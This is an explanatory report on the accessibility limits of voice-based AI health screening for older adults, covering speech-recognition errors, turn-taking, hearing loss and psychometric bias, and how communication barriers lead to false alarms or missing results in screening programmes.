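# Accessibility limits of voice-based AI health assessment for older adults

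## What is a voice-based health assessment, and which older people find it hard to use?

A voice assessment is a health assessment in which software asks questions aloud and interprets the spoken answers. People take it by telephone, on a tablet or through a smart speaker, and it covers topics a nurse would otherwise ask about, such as falls, medicines, mood and memory. Its usual purpose is screening, which quickly identifies people who need a full examination but does not give a diagnosis.

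In a voice-based health assessment, people don't have to fill in a written form, use a keyboard or read small print, but they do have to hear the questions and answer in a way the software can process, at a pace it allows.

### One question, step by step

The World Falls Guidelines recommend the "three key questions", a short questionnaire for older people, for screening whole populations, according to *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention in Older People* (2026). One of the questions is "Have you fallen in the past year?" In an automated phone call, this question passes through a series of separate programs, which engineers call a cascade. Most practical spoken dialogue systems still use a cascade, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026).

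A text-to-speech (TTS) program reads the written question aloud in a synthetic voice, and the person hears it over the telephone. A standard telephone line carries almost no sound above 4,000 hertz, and the person cannot see a speaker's face. Someone who hears only "Have you ... in the past year?" may ask for a repeat, guess, or say yes out of politeness.

Suppose a person answers "No", pauses, then adds "Well, I did slip in the bath in March." The system has to detect when the speaker has finished, which is called endpointing, and it usually does this by measuring the length of a silence. According to *DualTurn* (2026), a paper that proposes a replacement, production systems still depend on such timeouts, which cause both slow replies and interruptions. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues,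 2026) lists the default settings of two open-source frameworks for building voice agents. Pipecat's detector registers a silence after 0.2 seconds and LiveKit's after 0.55 seconds, and each framework also runs a small model that predicts whether the turn is over. If the model wrongly predicts that the turn is over at the pause, the system keeps the "No" and moves on while the person is still talking about the bath.

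Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text. Researchers measure its accuracy by word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. WER gives every word the same weight, so it is a poor guide to whether the transcript preserves the meaning of an answer. If a woman says "I have not fallen this year" and the transcript reads "I have fallen this year", the WER is 17% (one word in six), but the transcript reverses her answer. If she says "Oh no dear, I haven't fallen at all" and the transcript reads "no I haven't fallen", the WER is 50% even though the meaning is unchanged.

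Popoca Moran and colleagues played recorded lines from one Spanish speaker to voice agents that negotiate freight rates. The two cascaded agents had word error rates of about 6% and 5%, but an error rate of about 13% on sums of money. Freight negotiation is very different from geriatric assessment, but answers about doses, dates and the number of falls can also depend on a single word.

The next program turns the text into a form entry. A simple script searches for "yes" or "no" and repeats the question if it finds neither. A large language model can classify "I slipped in the bath" as a fall, or generate a follow-up question. Some systems use both approaches. *DiAbot* (2026) describes a dementia-screening system that combines a language model with a fixed decision tree, so that a clinician can trace how the answers led to the rating.

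A voice agent can also record a stray word as an answer. Listeners murmur "mm" or "ok", which linguists call backchannels, to show that they are following. In the freight experiment, an "ok" spoken over the agent led it to register an agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls. The counts are small and the frameworks ran on default settings, but a person who says "yes, yes" while the falls question is still playing also risks having those words recorded as an answer.

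The answer then counts towards a score. *Cost of Falls Averted and Burden Prevented by Conversational Voice AI* (Buckley, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes a call that covers seven fall-risk indicators, including needing the hands to rise, an unsteady gait and fear of falling. Two or more indicators count as a high burden. The software writes the result into a report for a clinician, who may see a ticked box but not what the person said. The box can be wrong even if the call was fluent and friendly. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluation works and found that only 13 checked what the agent had done or recorded.

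In human conversation, the most common gap between turns is under 200 milliseconds. The freight agents took a median of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds to give a substantive reply, and using an outside tool to look up or save information added about a second. During a silence that long, a person may well repeat the answer or say "Hello?", which the software then has to process too.

### How speech-to-speech models change the chain

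Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe three generations of voice system at OpenAI. The first was the cascade, which discards tone and pacing when it converts speech to text. The second used one model to take in and produce audio, but a separate turn detector still controlled when the model could start responding. The third, GPT-Live, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time, and it needs no turn detector. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in September 2026 (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026), so companies that build health calls can now use it.

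Older callers could benefit from GPT-Live. In the freight comparison, it had an error rate of about 3% on amounts and never treated a murmured "ok" as an agreement. One remaining problem is the written record. Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's servers still derive a transcript from the continuous speech, because other parts of the product need discrete messages. If a health service files such a transcript, its record could differ from what the voice model responded to during the call.

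A cascade also gives a clinic more control. A clinic that wants to give an 85-year-old three seconds to think can lengthen the cascade's silence timeout. Popoca Moran and colleagues list GPT-Live's equivalent as internal and not configurable. Negi and colleagues point out that a cascade also leaves intermediate results that an auditor can inspect, which makes it easier to find the step at which an answer went wrong.

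### Three kinds of assessment

Voice assessments differ in what they treat as evidence, and a barrier such as hearing loss does different damage in each.

Spoken questionnaires ask for facts, such as whether the person has fallen, what medicines they take, and whether they can bathe or shop alone. An error puts a false fact in the record. This is often easy to fix, because the software can repeat or rephrase the question, or a relative can help, without invalidating the answer.

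Spoken cognitive tests score how well a person performs a task. In a recall task, the person hears a list of words and repeats it some minutes later. In a fluency task, the person names as many animals as possible in a minute. Poor hearing or speech recognition errors can be mistaken for poor performance, for example when the person never heard a word on the list or the recogniser missed an animal they named. Repeating a question works for a questionnaire, but repeating a word list changes the test's difficulty and can invalidate the result.

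The tests clinicians know best are the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), both short and scored out of 30. The MoCA covers executive function (planning and switching between tasks), attention, language, visuospatial ability, orientation and delayed recall. Parts of it require drawing, so they cannot be given in a phone call. The Telephone Interview for Cognitive Status, an older test that a human examiner gives by phone, has no visuospatial section, according to the list of domains in *Validation of the Italian version of the In-Person Telephone Interview*.

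Clinicians often use these tests to look for mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves daily independence largely intact. Decline that disrupts daily life points towards dementia, which a test score alone cannot diagnose. Altuna (2026), in *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, adds that most brief tests were designed to detect established impairment rather than subtle MCI, and that education, culture, language and sensory ability all affect the score. A spoken version can have the same weaknesses as well as new ones.

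Classifiers assess cognition from the way a person talks, whatever the topic. Some use acoustic features, such as the length and number of pauses. Others use linguistic features, such as the variety of words, and usually need a transcript first. *A 60-second interpretable voice model for early dementia screening* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates dementia risk from a minute of natural speech, using fewer than ten features. Classifiers don't score individual answers, so there is no wrong answer that someone could notice and correct. Anything that alters speech can alter the result, including a poor phone connection or hesitation when speaking a second language.

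Research on language models focuses mainly on this last kind. In the scoping review *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease* (2026), 16 studies (64%) used a model to identify impairment from speech, text or records, and only one built a system that carried out the assessment itself.

Four measures describe how accurately these tools classify people. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the test flags, or one minus specificity. If a test clears 90 of 100 people without the condition, its specificity is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

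### Systems in use and on trial

The following systems were in use or under study in 2025 and 2026:

- OhioHealth, a US hospital group, has used phone calls by the company Hippocratic AI to assess fall risk before Medicare wellness visits. Four of the five authors of the analysis by Buckley and colleagues work for the company, which presents the calls in Hippocratic AI's *Improving Pre-Charting for Medicare Wellness Visits at OhioHealth* as a way to prepare patients' charts.
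- Kerssens, Phelps and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of a Conversational Agent*, tried a tablet agent with a pet avatar that brings STEADI, the US public health agency's fall-prevention programme, into the home.
- A rural programme in South Korea combines daily smart-speaker questions with automated well-being calls, and by default flags anyone who has not responded for three days, according to *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* (2025).
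- Serban and Vaidyanathan (2026) began to deploy automated conversations in the smart homes of people with dementia in the UK in late August 2026. The service handles routine queries, and the researchers also analyse the speech for signs of decline.
- Mili, a platform from the German company ki:elements, gives follow-up cognitive tests remotely, as Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, report.

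A call in the British project can be of two kinds at once, because a conversation about a household alert also provides data for a classifier.

### Who finds these systems hard to use

Hearing loss is the most common barrier. More than 25% of people over 60 worldwide have disabling hearing loss, according to WHO's *Deafness and hearing loss* (2026), which sets the threshold at 35 decibels in the better ear. Surveys that also count milder loss give much higher figures. In *Prevalence of Hearing Loss and Hearing Aid Use Among US Medicare Beneficiaries*, Reed, Garcia-Morales and colleagues (2023) used a threshold of 25 decibels and hearing tests that technicians gave in people's homes in 2021. They found hearing loss in 65.3% of Americans aged 71 and over, and in 96.2% of those aged 90 and over. More than half of those affected had mild loss. Only 29.2% of people with hearing loss used a hearing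 aid, so designers cannot assume that users have corrected hearing. The true prevalence may be somewhat higher, since people who missed the hearing test were poorer on average, and hearing loss was more common among poorer people.

The same national survey tested vision. *New Measures and Population Prevalence of Vision Impairment in NHATS* (Nagarajan and Ehrlich, 2023) reports that 27.8% of Americans over 70 had some vision impairment. The most common problem, found in 22.3%, was impaired near vision, which is needed to read a tablet or a letter of instructions. About 10% had impaired distance vision, and about 10% had impaired contrast sensitivity.

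Estimates of how many older people have both vision and hearing impairments depend heavily on the definition. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Vision and Hearing Impairments, Social Isolation, Depression, and Anxiety*, put the share at 25.5% of Americans over 70. This is very close to the 27.8% with any vision impairment, so the two analyses probably used different cut-offs for vision. Gopinath, Macken and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of dual sensory impairment in Australia*, counted only poor distance vision in the better eye, and found both impairments in 3.0% of Australians in their seventies and 9.1% of those aged 80 and over. The American figure is more relevant to a service planning for tablet users because it includes near vision.

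Hearing and vision impairments are more common in institutions. Among 132,880 nursing-home residents in Switzerland, 23.0% had both impairments and 34.3% had only one, according to *Association of hearing and vision impairment with cognitive impairment*.

Figures on literacy are weaker. Destatis' *Literacy of the world population* (2025), which cites the World Bank, gives a worldwide illiteracy rate of 13% in 2023 for everyone aged 15 and over. Older people have lower literacy rates in the countries that report them separately. In Mali, only 19% of people aged 65 and over could read and write in 2018, according to Trading Economics' *Mali*, which reproduces World Bank data. Esparon's *Elderly population bears the brunt of illiteracy* (2025) reports from national statistics that older people make up nearly 60% of those in Seychelles who cannot read or write effectively. Our World in Data's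 *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) explains that "literate" here means able to read and write a simple sentence. Many people who meet this standard could not follow written health instructions.

Unfamiliarity with the device adds to these difficulties. *A Review of Challenges in Speech-based Conversational AI for Elderly Care* (Klaassen, van Dijk and Spruit, 2024) covers ten studies with 241 older users, most of whom had little experience with technology. In all ten studies, people had trouble phrasing commands because they spoke in long, complex sentences or paused too long. Nine studies reported problems with speech recognition, and some people spoke too softly to activate the device. Most of the studies took cognitively healthy participants, so cognitive impairment does not explain these difficulties. The studies looked at smart speakers that wait for a command. In an assessment call,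 the software leads, so people don't need a wake word, but pauses and quiet speech remain a problem.

### Dialect, accent and second-language speech

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, and everyone has one. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by people in a region or social group, with its own words, grammar and pronunciation. Second-language speech is speech in a language that the person learned after their first. It usually has a noticeable accent, and it can also involve a smaller vocabulary, unusual grammar and slower word-finding.

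An unfamiliar accent, a dialect or a second language can each interfere with the falls question. The recogniser may transcribe "fallen" as another word if the accent is unfamiliar. A dialect speaker may say "I haven't fell nowhere", and a script written for standard wording may find no answer even in an accurate transcript. A second-language speaker who knows exactly what happened may pause to search for the word "stumbled" long enough for the system to end the turn, and a classifier may then count the pause as a sign of decline. Many older people fit more than one of these descriptions, such as a migrant who learned English from neighbours with a strong regional dialect.

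## How does a communication barrier become a wrong screening result?

A communication barrier can lower a person's score for a reason unrelated to the condition (construct-irrelevant variance), make particular questions unfair to a group (differential item functioning, or DIF), or stop people from finishing, which leaves them out of the statistics (differential missingness). Lower scores mostly lead to unnecessary examinations for healthy people, but when scores are missing, the usual result is that illness goes undetected.

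### Low scores with the wrong cause

A construct is the characteristic a test is meant to measure, such as memory. Construct-irrelevant variance is any difference in scores caused by something else. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, joint guidance from three US professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), uses this term.

*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) distinguishes target skills, which the test should measure, from access skills, which people need in order to show what they can do. In a word-recall test taken by phone, memory is the target skill, and the access skills include hearing the words, knowing the language and speaking clearly enough for the speech recogniser. A woman who hears only eight of ten words and remembers them all gets the same score as a woman who hears all ten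 and forgets two. Language can be both an access skill and a target skill, because trouble finding words can be a symptom of dementia.

One way to check for an access problem is to change the task so that it no longer requires the access skill. *Association of Vision Impairment With Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Domains* describes a clinic study in which people with poor sight did worse on the parts of the MMSE that depend on vision. The gap disappeared when the researchers replaced those parts with items that didn't require sight.

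Construct-irrelevant variance can also raise a score, for example when a daughter repeats the word list to her father.

### Questions that are harder for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of passing the same item. The idea dates from a 1979 definition by Scheuneman, quoted in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018). Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that a difference in pass rates alone is not DIF. For example, people with hearing loss are older on average, so more of them may really have memory problems. A memory item shows DIF only if pass rates still differ between people with and without hearing loss whose memory is equally good.

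Mood questions can have DIF too. In *Differential item functioning of the Geriatric Depression Scale‐short form*, Renn, Cross and colleagues (2026) analysed how 14,077 people at US Alzheimer's research centres answered a 15-question depression screen. Thirteen questions showed DIF for at least one characteristic. Primary language affected three of them, which asked about satisfaction with life, energy and fear that something bad will happen. A score of 5 or more suggests possible depression, so one unfair question can move a person from 4 to 5 and trigger a follow-up. The researchers excluded anyone who left a question unanswered, so their results don't cover people who could not complete the screen.

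Small effects can add up across a test. Suppose a poor phone line makes people with hearing loss 5 percentage points less likely to answer each of 30 one-point questions correctly. Their average score falls by 1.5 points, even though no single question looks very unfair. Wallin and Huang note that effects in the same direction accumulate in the total, while effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

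### How researchers test for DIF

To compare people of equal ability, researchers need a measure of ability, and often the best one they have is the test that contains the suspect item. They therefore choose anchor items, which they assume are equally hard for both groups, to put the groups on a common scale. A statistical model then estimates each person's ability and checks whether group membership still predicts the answer to another item after accounting for ability. If people with and without hearing loss do equally well on the anchors but differ in how well they repeat a spoken phrase, the phrase item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

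The result depends on the anchors. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, two of which are easier for one group. They measure the advantage in log odds, where 0.8 means about 2.2 times the odds of a correct answer. The table shows what happens if a researcher wrongly chooses item 5 as the anchor.

| Item | Group's true advantage | Apparent advantage with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
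| 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The three fair items now look unfair, the most biased item looks fair, and the group's average ability appears 0.8 higher than it is. Both versions predict exactly the same answers, so collecting more answers would not show which is right.

If a bad phone line makes all five items harder by 0.8 for people with hearing loss, any item the researcher picks as the anchor will be biased. Setting its bias to zero also sets the others to zero, so the researcher finds no DIF and concludes that people with hearing loss have poorer memories.

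Voice assessments are particularly at risk of bias that affects every item, because every question passes through the same synthetic voice, phone line and recogniser. The bias will vary somewhat between items, since a bad line interferes less with a yes-or-no question than with a word list. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can detect these differences, but not the part of the bias that all the items share.

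### People without a score: the CHARLS-HCAP survey

Differential missingness means that some groups leave more items or whole tests unfinished than others. A national survey in China shows how common this can be. In 2018, the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS) gave people aged 60 and over the Harmonized Cognitive Assessment Protocol (HCAP), which had 32 cognitive items. *Language, literacy, and sensory impairments and missing cognitive test scores* (Gross, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results of 9,755 participants. Human interviewers gave the tests in person, so speech recognition and synthetic voices did not affect the results.

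The survey team had translated the American test closely into Mandarin, without adapting it for people who could not read, hear or see well. About 54% of the participants probably did not speak Mandarin, 36% were illiterate, 29% had possible hearing impairment and 31% possible vision impairment. Interviewers improvised translations into other languages and dialects.

On average, 13% of participants had no score on a given item. The share ranged from 1.5% for naming a pencil or a watch to 65% for naming a cactus, which Gross and colleagues consider culturally unfamiliar in China. Half the participants had no score for writing a sentence, about a third had none for repeatedly subtracting seven, and 18% to 22% had none on the word-list tasks.

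Each barrier made missing scores more likely, but the researchers found much less evidence of DIF:

| Barrier | Items with more missing scores (of 32) | Items with statistically significant DIF (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken language | 26 | 1 (likely non-Mandarin compared with confirmed Mandarin speakers) |
| Illiteracy | 31 | 16 |
| Possible hearing impairment | 22 | 9 |
| Possible vision impairment | 11 | 7 |

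Most of the differential item functioning (DIF) was very small. Gross and colleagues treated an odds ratio between 0.66 and 1.5 as negligible. The largest effects were for illiteracy, with odds ratios of 0.59 for knowing the year and 0.58 for writing a sentence. Correcting for DIF made little difference to people's overall scores.

The figures on missing scores have weaknesses. Testers normally mark "don't know" as a wrong answer, but Gross and colleagues counted it as missing because the interviewers had used the codes inconsistently. The data include 1,313 people with no score for immediate word recall and no recorded reason, although most of them completed the other tests. The analysis of missing scores did not adjust for age, education or cognition, so some of the apparent effect of illiteracy may come from lack of schooling or from dementia. The hearing-impaired group also included people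 who had refused the word-list or fluency task because of poor hearing, so part of the link between hearing impairment and missing scores on those tasks comes from how the group was defined.

*Impact of Hearing Impairment on Missingness of Cognitive Test Scores* (Deal, Gross and colleagues, 2020) is an American study of 3,602 adults aged 72 to 94 whose hearing was measured. Those with moderate or worse hearing loss were 1.40 times as likely as those with normal hearing to have no score for recalling a spoken story, and 1.35 times as likely to have none for repeating digits backwards. They were also 1.48 times as likely to lack a score on a written test, so failing to hear the questions cannot fully explain the missing scores.

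### Do these results clear the questions?

Finding little differential item functioning (DIF) would show that the questions are fair if the people with scores were similar to the people without them. But if poor hearing makes a phrase hard to repeat, and the people who hear it worst give no answer, the analysis includes mainly people who heard it well enough, and the question looks fair.

In *The effect of missing data and imputation on the detection of bias*, Nichols, Deal and colleagues (2022) tested this by deleting scores from a US study of 3,580 older adults. When they deleted scores at random within a disadvantaged group, such as people with hearing loss, the estimates of differential item functioning (DIF) showed no systematic error. When they deleted only scores below the median, the items looked easier for that group than they were. The typical error was 0.03 standard deviations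 with 10% of scores missing, 0.08 with 30% and 0.14 with 50%. With half the scores missing, 35% of the conclusions about DIF changed. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, reduced the error with 50% missing from 0.14 to 0.08.

These errors are modest. The smallest effect that Gross and colleagues counted as meaningful converts to roughly 0.24 standard deviations. Missing scores could therefore have hidden moderate bias in the sentence-writing and cactus items, but probably not a very large bias in items that nearly everyone completed. A bias shared by all the items is a bigger concern because it could go undetected at any size.

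A DIF analysis can also miss even an obvious barrier if people are put in the wrong groups or interviewers help them. One item in the Chinese survey required participants to read the command "close your eyes" and obey it, yet Gross and colleagues found no DIF by illiteracy. Missing scores cannot explain this, because 3,491 people were classed as illiterate and only 816 participants lacked a score on the item. About 82% of those with a score passed, so at least 1,000 people classed as illiterate must have passed a reading test. Some may have been able to read a little, and some interviewers may have read the command aloud. The researchers also had to infer literacy from schooling for 47% of participants, which may have put some in the wrong group.

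The near absence of DIF by language is also surprising given results from India. *Cross-national harmonization of cognitive measures across HRS HCAP (USA) and LASI-DAD (India)* compares the American tests with versions that a research team had carefully adapted into 12 languages. Only 4 of 10 memory items and 5 of 12 language items worked the same way in both countries. Differences between the countries, as well as the languages, may have contributed, but the result still makes it hard to believe that improvised translation in China had almost no effect.

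Better evidence in favour of the tests comes from the United States. In *Measuring Cognitive Function in Older Adults With Sensory Loss*, Deal, Nichols and colleagues (2023) report that sensory loss caused some differential item functioning (DIF) in two long-running studies, but not enough to change scores much. They conclude that sensory loss may have little effect on scores in well-run research. The review *Hearing Loss and Cognition* likewise concludes that sensory loss did not bias results for the vast majority of participants. However, Gross and colleagues point out that the participants in these samples were highly educated and spoke English, which may have helped them compensate for poor hearing or sight.

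In *What Am I Measuring?*, an earlier analysis of the same two studies, Nichols, Swenor and colleagues (2020) found DIF by hearing loss even in tests that do not require hearing. They suggest that coping with a sensory impairment uses up mental effort. A badly chosen anchor could produce the same pattern, as in the five-item example.

Together, the American results are good evidence that a skilled examiner can get a fair score from most people with sensory loss who complete the tests. They do not show that software can do the same over the phone, and they provide little evidence about people who cannot finish. Many other studies lacked the hearing or vision measurements needed to check whether scores were fair to people with sensory loss. *Assessment of Hearing or Vision Impairment in Studies Collecting Cognitive Data* (Liu, Assi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 81 long-term studies of older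 adults and found that only 37% had measured hearing objectively and 51% had measured vision.

In a voice assessment, a communication barrier can lead to a low score or a missing one, depending on the software's rules. If the software detects no speech before its timeout, it may score the item as zero, mark it as missing or end the call. A zero can make a healthy person look impaired, and a missing item can remove an impaired person from the results. A human interviewer who sees someone cupping an ear can record that the person could not hear.

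### What false alarms do to a screening programme

Suppose 100 people in a hypothetical group of 1,000 have cognitive impairment. A test with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of those 100. The table shows what happens if a communication barrier cuts the test's specificity from 90% to 70%.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Unimpaired people flagged | 90 | 270 |
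| All people flagged | 170 | 350 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 23% |

The clinic now has to examine 180 more people without finding any more cases. The example keeps sensitivity fixed for simplicity. In practice, a barrier that lowers everyone's score would also push additional impaired people below the cut-off. But even if the test caught all 100 impaired people, only 27% of the people it flagged would be impaired.

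A test's overall specificity can hide a higher rate of false alarms among people with a communication barrier. Suppose that 300 of the 900 unimpaired people have a barrier, and that the test's specificity is 70% for them and 90% for everyone else. The test wrongly flags 90 people with a barrier and 60 without one. Its overall specificity is 83%, but the third of unimpaired people who have a barrier receive 60% of the false alarms.

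A person who gets a false alarm on a dementia screen may worry for weeks and travel to unnecessary appointments. The extra referrals also lengthen the wait for people who are ill. A false alarm on a depression or falls screen does similar harm, although a clinician can often correct it more quickly.

### What missing results do to a screening programme

Now suppose 30 of the 100 impaired people cannot finish the test, perhaps because they cannot hear the questions or the system keeps interrupting them. The test flags 80% of the remaining 70, or 56 people. If the evaluators leave out everyone who did not finish, they report a sensitivity of 80%, although the programme found only 56 of the 100 people with the condition. It missed 44, of whom 14 received a wrong all-clear and 30 received no result.

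Evaluators can avoid this by reporting unfinished tests separately for people with and without the condition. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes a six-cell table for inconclusive results, and the table below uses the same layout for unfinished tests. It assumes that 90 of the 900 unimpaired people also fail to finish and that specificity is 90% among those who finish.

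| | Impaired | Unimpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 81 |
| Cleared | 14 | 729 |
| Did not finish | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

A quarter of the people who did not finish the test are impaired (30 of 120), compared with 8% of those who did (70 of 880). Leaving out unfinished tests therefore makes impairment look rarer, as well as making the test look better.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter calculation called "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error. If evaluators also count unfinished tests as errors, sensitivity in the example falls from 80% to 56% and specificity from 90% to 81%. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* already applies this rule to AI, counting ChatGPT's inconclusive answers as misclassifications when measuring how well it identifies ovarian tumours.

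The strict figures can be too low. In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) found in simulations that intention to diagnose underestimates accuracy. The method counts people who do not finish as missed if they are impaired and as wrongly flagged if they are not. A real service would treat both groups the same way because it doesn't yet know who is impaired.

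The harm depends on what the service does next. If it does nothing more, the 30 impaired people lose the chance of an earlier diagnosis, treatment for any reversible cause, and time to plan while they can still take part in decisions. In a falls or medicines call, an unfinished assessment could miss a dangerous drug combination or a recent fall. If the service instead offers an in-person examination to everyone who is flagged or does not finish, it reaches 86 of the 100 impaired people, but has to examine 257 people rather than 137.

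## What does hearing loss do to a spoken test?

Hearing loss lowers scores on spoken tests because people miss some words and work harder to understand the rest, which leaves less capacity for remembering or calculating. In experiments, the average drop ranges from about two points out of 30 to most of the points, depending on how much of the speech people can hear. But dementia is also more common among people with hearing loss, so a low score can come from poor hearing, cognitive decline or both.

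### How hearing changes with age

Gaeta, Azzarello and colleagues (2019) explain in *Effect of Reduced Audibility on Mini-Mental State Examination Scores* that age-related hearing loss usually develops slowly in both ears and affects high-pitched sounds first. Vowels are fairly loud and low-pitched. Many consonants, such as "s", "f" and "t", are quieter and higher, but listeners need them to tell words apart. Someone with high-frequency hearing loss may hear that a person is speaking but confuse "cap" with "cat". If "cap" is a word in a memory test and they later recall "cat", the examiner marks a memory error.

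Turning up the volume only partly helps. *On the Possible Overestimation of Cognitive Decline* (Füllgrabe, 2020) describes two changes in the ageing ear besides reduced sensitivity. The ear becomes worse at separating neighbouring frequencies, so speech and background noise blur together. Sounds also seem to get louder abnormally fast as the volume rises, so the range between too faint and too loud narrows.

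People with hearing loss have more trouble with speech in noise than a hearing test in a quiet room would suggest. In *Impact of Hearing Loss and Amplification on Performance on a Cognitive Screening Test*, Saunders, Odgear and colleagues (2018) tested people with hearing loss who did not use hearing aids. At a volume set for each listener, this group recognised 90% of single words in quiet, compared with 95% for people with normal hearing. But to catch half the key words in noisy sentences, they needed the speech to be 2.6 decibels stronger relative to the noise than people with normal hearing did, or nearly twice the power. Regular hearing-aid users, tested without their aids, needed about six times the power.

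### What a phone or smart speaker takes away

A standard phone line removes high frequencies that carry much of the energy of an "s" or an "f". People with severe high-frequency hearing loss could not hear much of this energy anyway. The line probably does more harm to people with milder loss, who can still make out these consonants face to face.

A phone call also hides the speaker's lips, which help listeners distinguish similar sounds such as "m" and "n". *Lombard effect, intelligibility, ambient noise, and willingness to spend time and money* measured how well older adults with moderate to severe hearing loss understood speech without hearing aids or a face to watch. The speech came from a mannequin one metre away, at a normal conversational level and with only faint background noise. The listeners understood about half of it.

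Smart speakers can reproduce higher frequencies than a standard phone line, but people often listen to them from across a room. In open air, sound falls by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Indoors, echoes reduce this drop but make speech less clear. A television next to the listener is just as loud however far away the smart speaker is, and turning up a small loudspeaker can add distortion.

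### Experiments with simulated hearing loss

To find out how much audibility alone affects a score, researchers can make a test harder to hear for people whose cognition is intact. Jorgensen, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of decreased audibility on MMSE performance*, did this with 125 young adults who had normal hearing. They randomly assigned each person to hear the MMSE either unaltered or through one of four filters that imitated hearing loss, without telling them which. The Hearing Review reports the average scores:

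| Simulated hearing loss | Average MMSE score (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.7 |
| Mild to moderately severe | 27.6 |
| Mild to severe | 16.8 |
| Moderate to severe | 10.4 |
| Severe to profound | 4.2 |

Random assignment makes it very likely that the filters caused these differences. Scores stayed near normal until people could hear only about 40% of the speech information, then fell by more than ten points. With a drop that steep, a modest change in volume or distance could decide whether a person passes. Even in the group with the mildest simulated loss, whose average score was normal, 16% of people scored low enough to risk a misdiagnosis of dementia.

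The size of the effect may differ in older people. Jorgensen and colleagues caution that older listeners have usually had years to adapt to their hearing loss and may be better at using context. However, the filters only made sounds fainter and did not imitate the distortion in a damaged ear.

Gaeta and colleagues compared simulated and real hearing loss. They recruited 30 hearing-aid users aged 61 to 78 and 30 adults aged 20 to 32 with normal hearing. Everyone had scored at least 26 on the MoCA, which the older group took with their hearing aids in. The older group then took a recorded MMSE without their aids. Each younger person heard a version of the recording filtered to match the hearing of one older participant.

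Fourteen of the 30 older participants and eight of the 30 younger ones scored below the normal range, even though the speech was at conversational volume and the background noise was low. The average score was 21.9 for the older group and 24.3 for the younger group. Scores in both groups ranged from 1 to 30, so some people could answer almost nothing while others had no difficulty.

The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant, and Gaeta and colleagues conclude that reduced audibility was the main cause of the low scores. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of scores suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from 2 points in the older group's favour to 7 points against it, so distortion or ageing could still have a substantial effect.

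Among people without a bachelor's degree, the older group scored 12 points lower than the younger group, while graduates showed no significant difference between age groups. Gaeta and colleagues suggest that more educated listeners are better at working out missed words from context. The 12-point estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 6 to 18), but a correction based on graduates may not suit everyone.

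### When people hear the words but forget them

A person with hearing loss can recognise every word and still do worse on a memory test. Understanding unclear speech takes attention and working memory, the limited capacity for holding and using information over a few seconds. Someone still working out one digit has less capacity left to rehearse the earlier ones. Researchers call this explanation the effortfulness hypothesis.

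Füllgrabe tested the effect of simulated hearing loss on spoken tests with 56 students aged 18 to 22. Thirty heard normal recordings, and 26 heard recordings processed to imitate the hearing of an average 75-year-old. The processing made sounds fainter and imitated a reduced ability to separate frequencies and abnormal loudness growth. The students repeated strings of digits forwards in one task and backwards in another. In a third, they judged whether sentences made sense while remembering one word from each.

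The simulated-loss group scored 8 percentage points lower on digits forwards and 10 points lower on each of the other two tasks. They also averaged 7.4 errors in judging the sentences, compared with 1.5 in the other group. After the memory tests, Füllgrabe replayed the material and asked the simulated-loss group to repeat what they heard. All 26 recognised all nine digits. Six missed some of the words they had needed to remember from the sentences, but leaving those six out did not remove the difference between the groups.

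This is good evidence that effort matters, though the digit check was easier than the memory test. Someone who can recognise a single digit, after hearing the same nine many times, may still mishear digits in a fast sequence, so some of the drop could have come from mishearing.

The result matters for voice assessments because the MoCA and several other test batteries include digit strings. A system that checks hearing by asking "Can you hear me?" could get an honest "yes" from someone who will still lose points because listening takes effort.

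### Testing the same person in different ways

Another approach is to test the same people under two conditions. Any lasting cognitive decline is present both times, so a difference in scores must come from the conditions or from practice, fatigue or chance.

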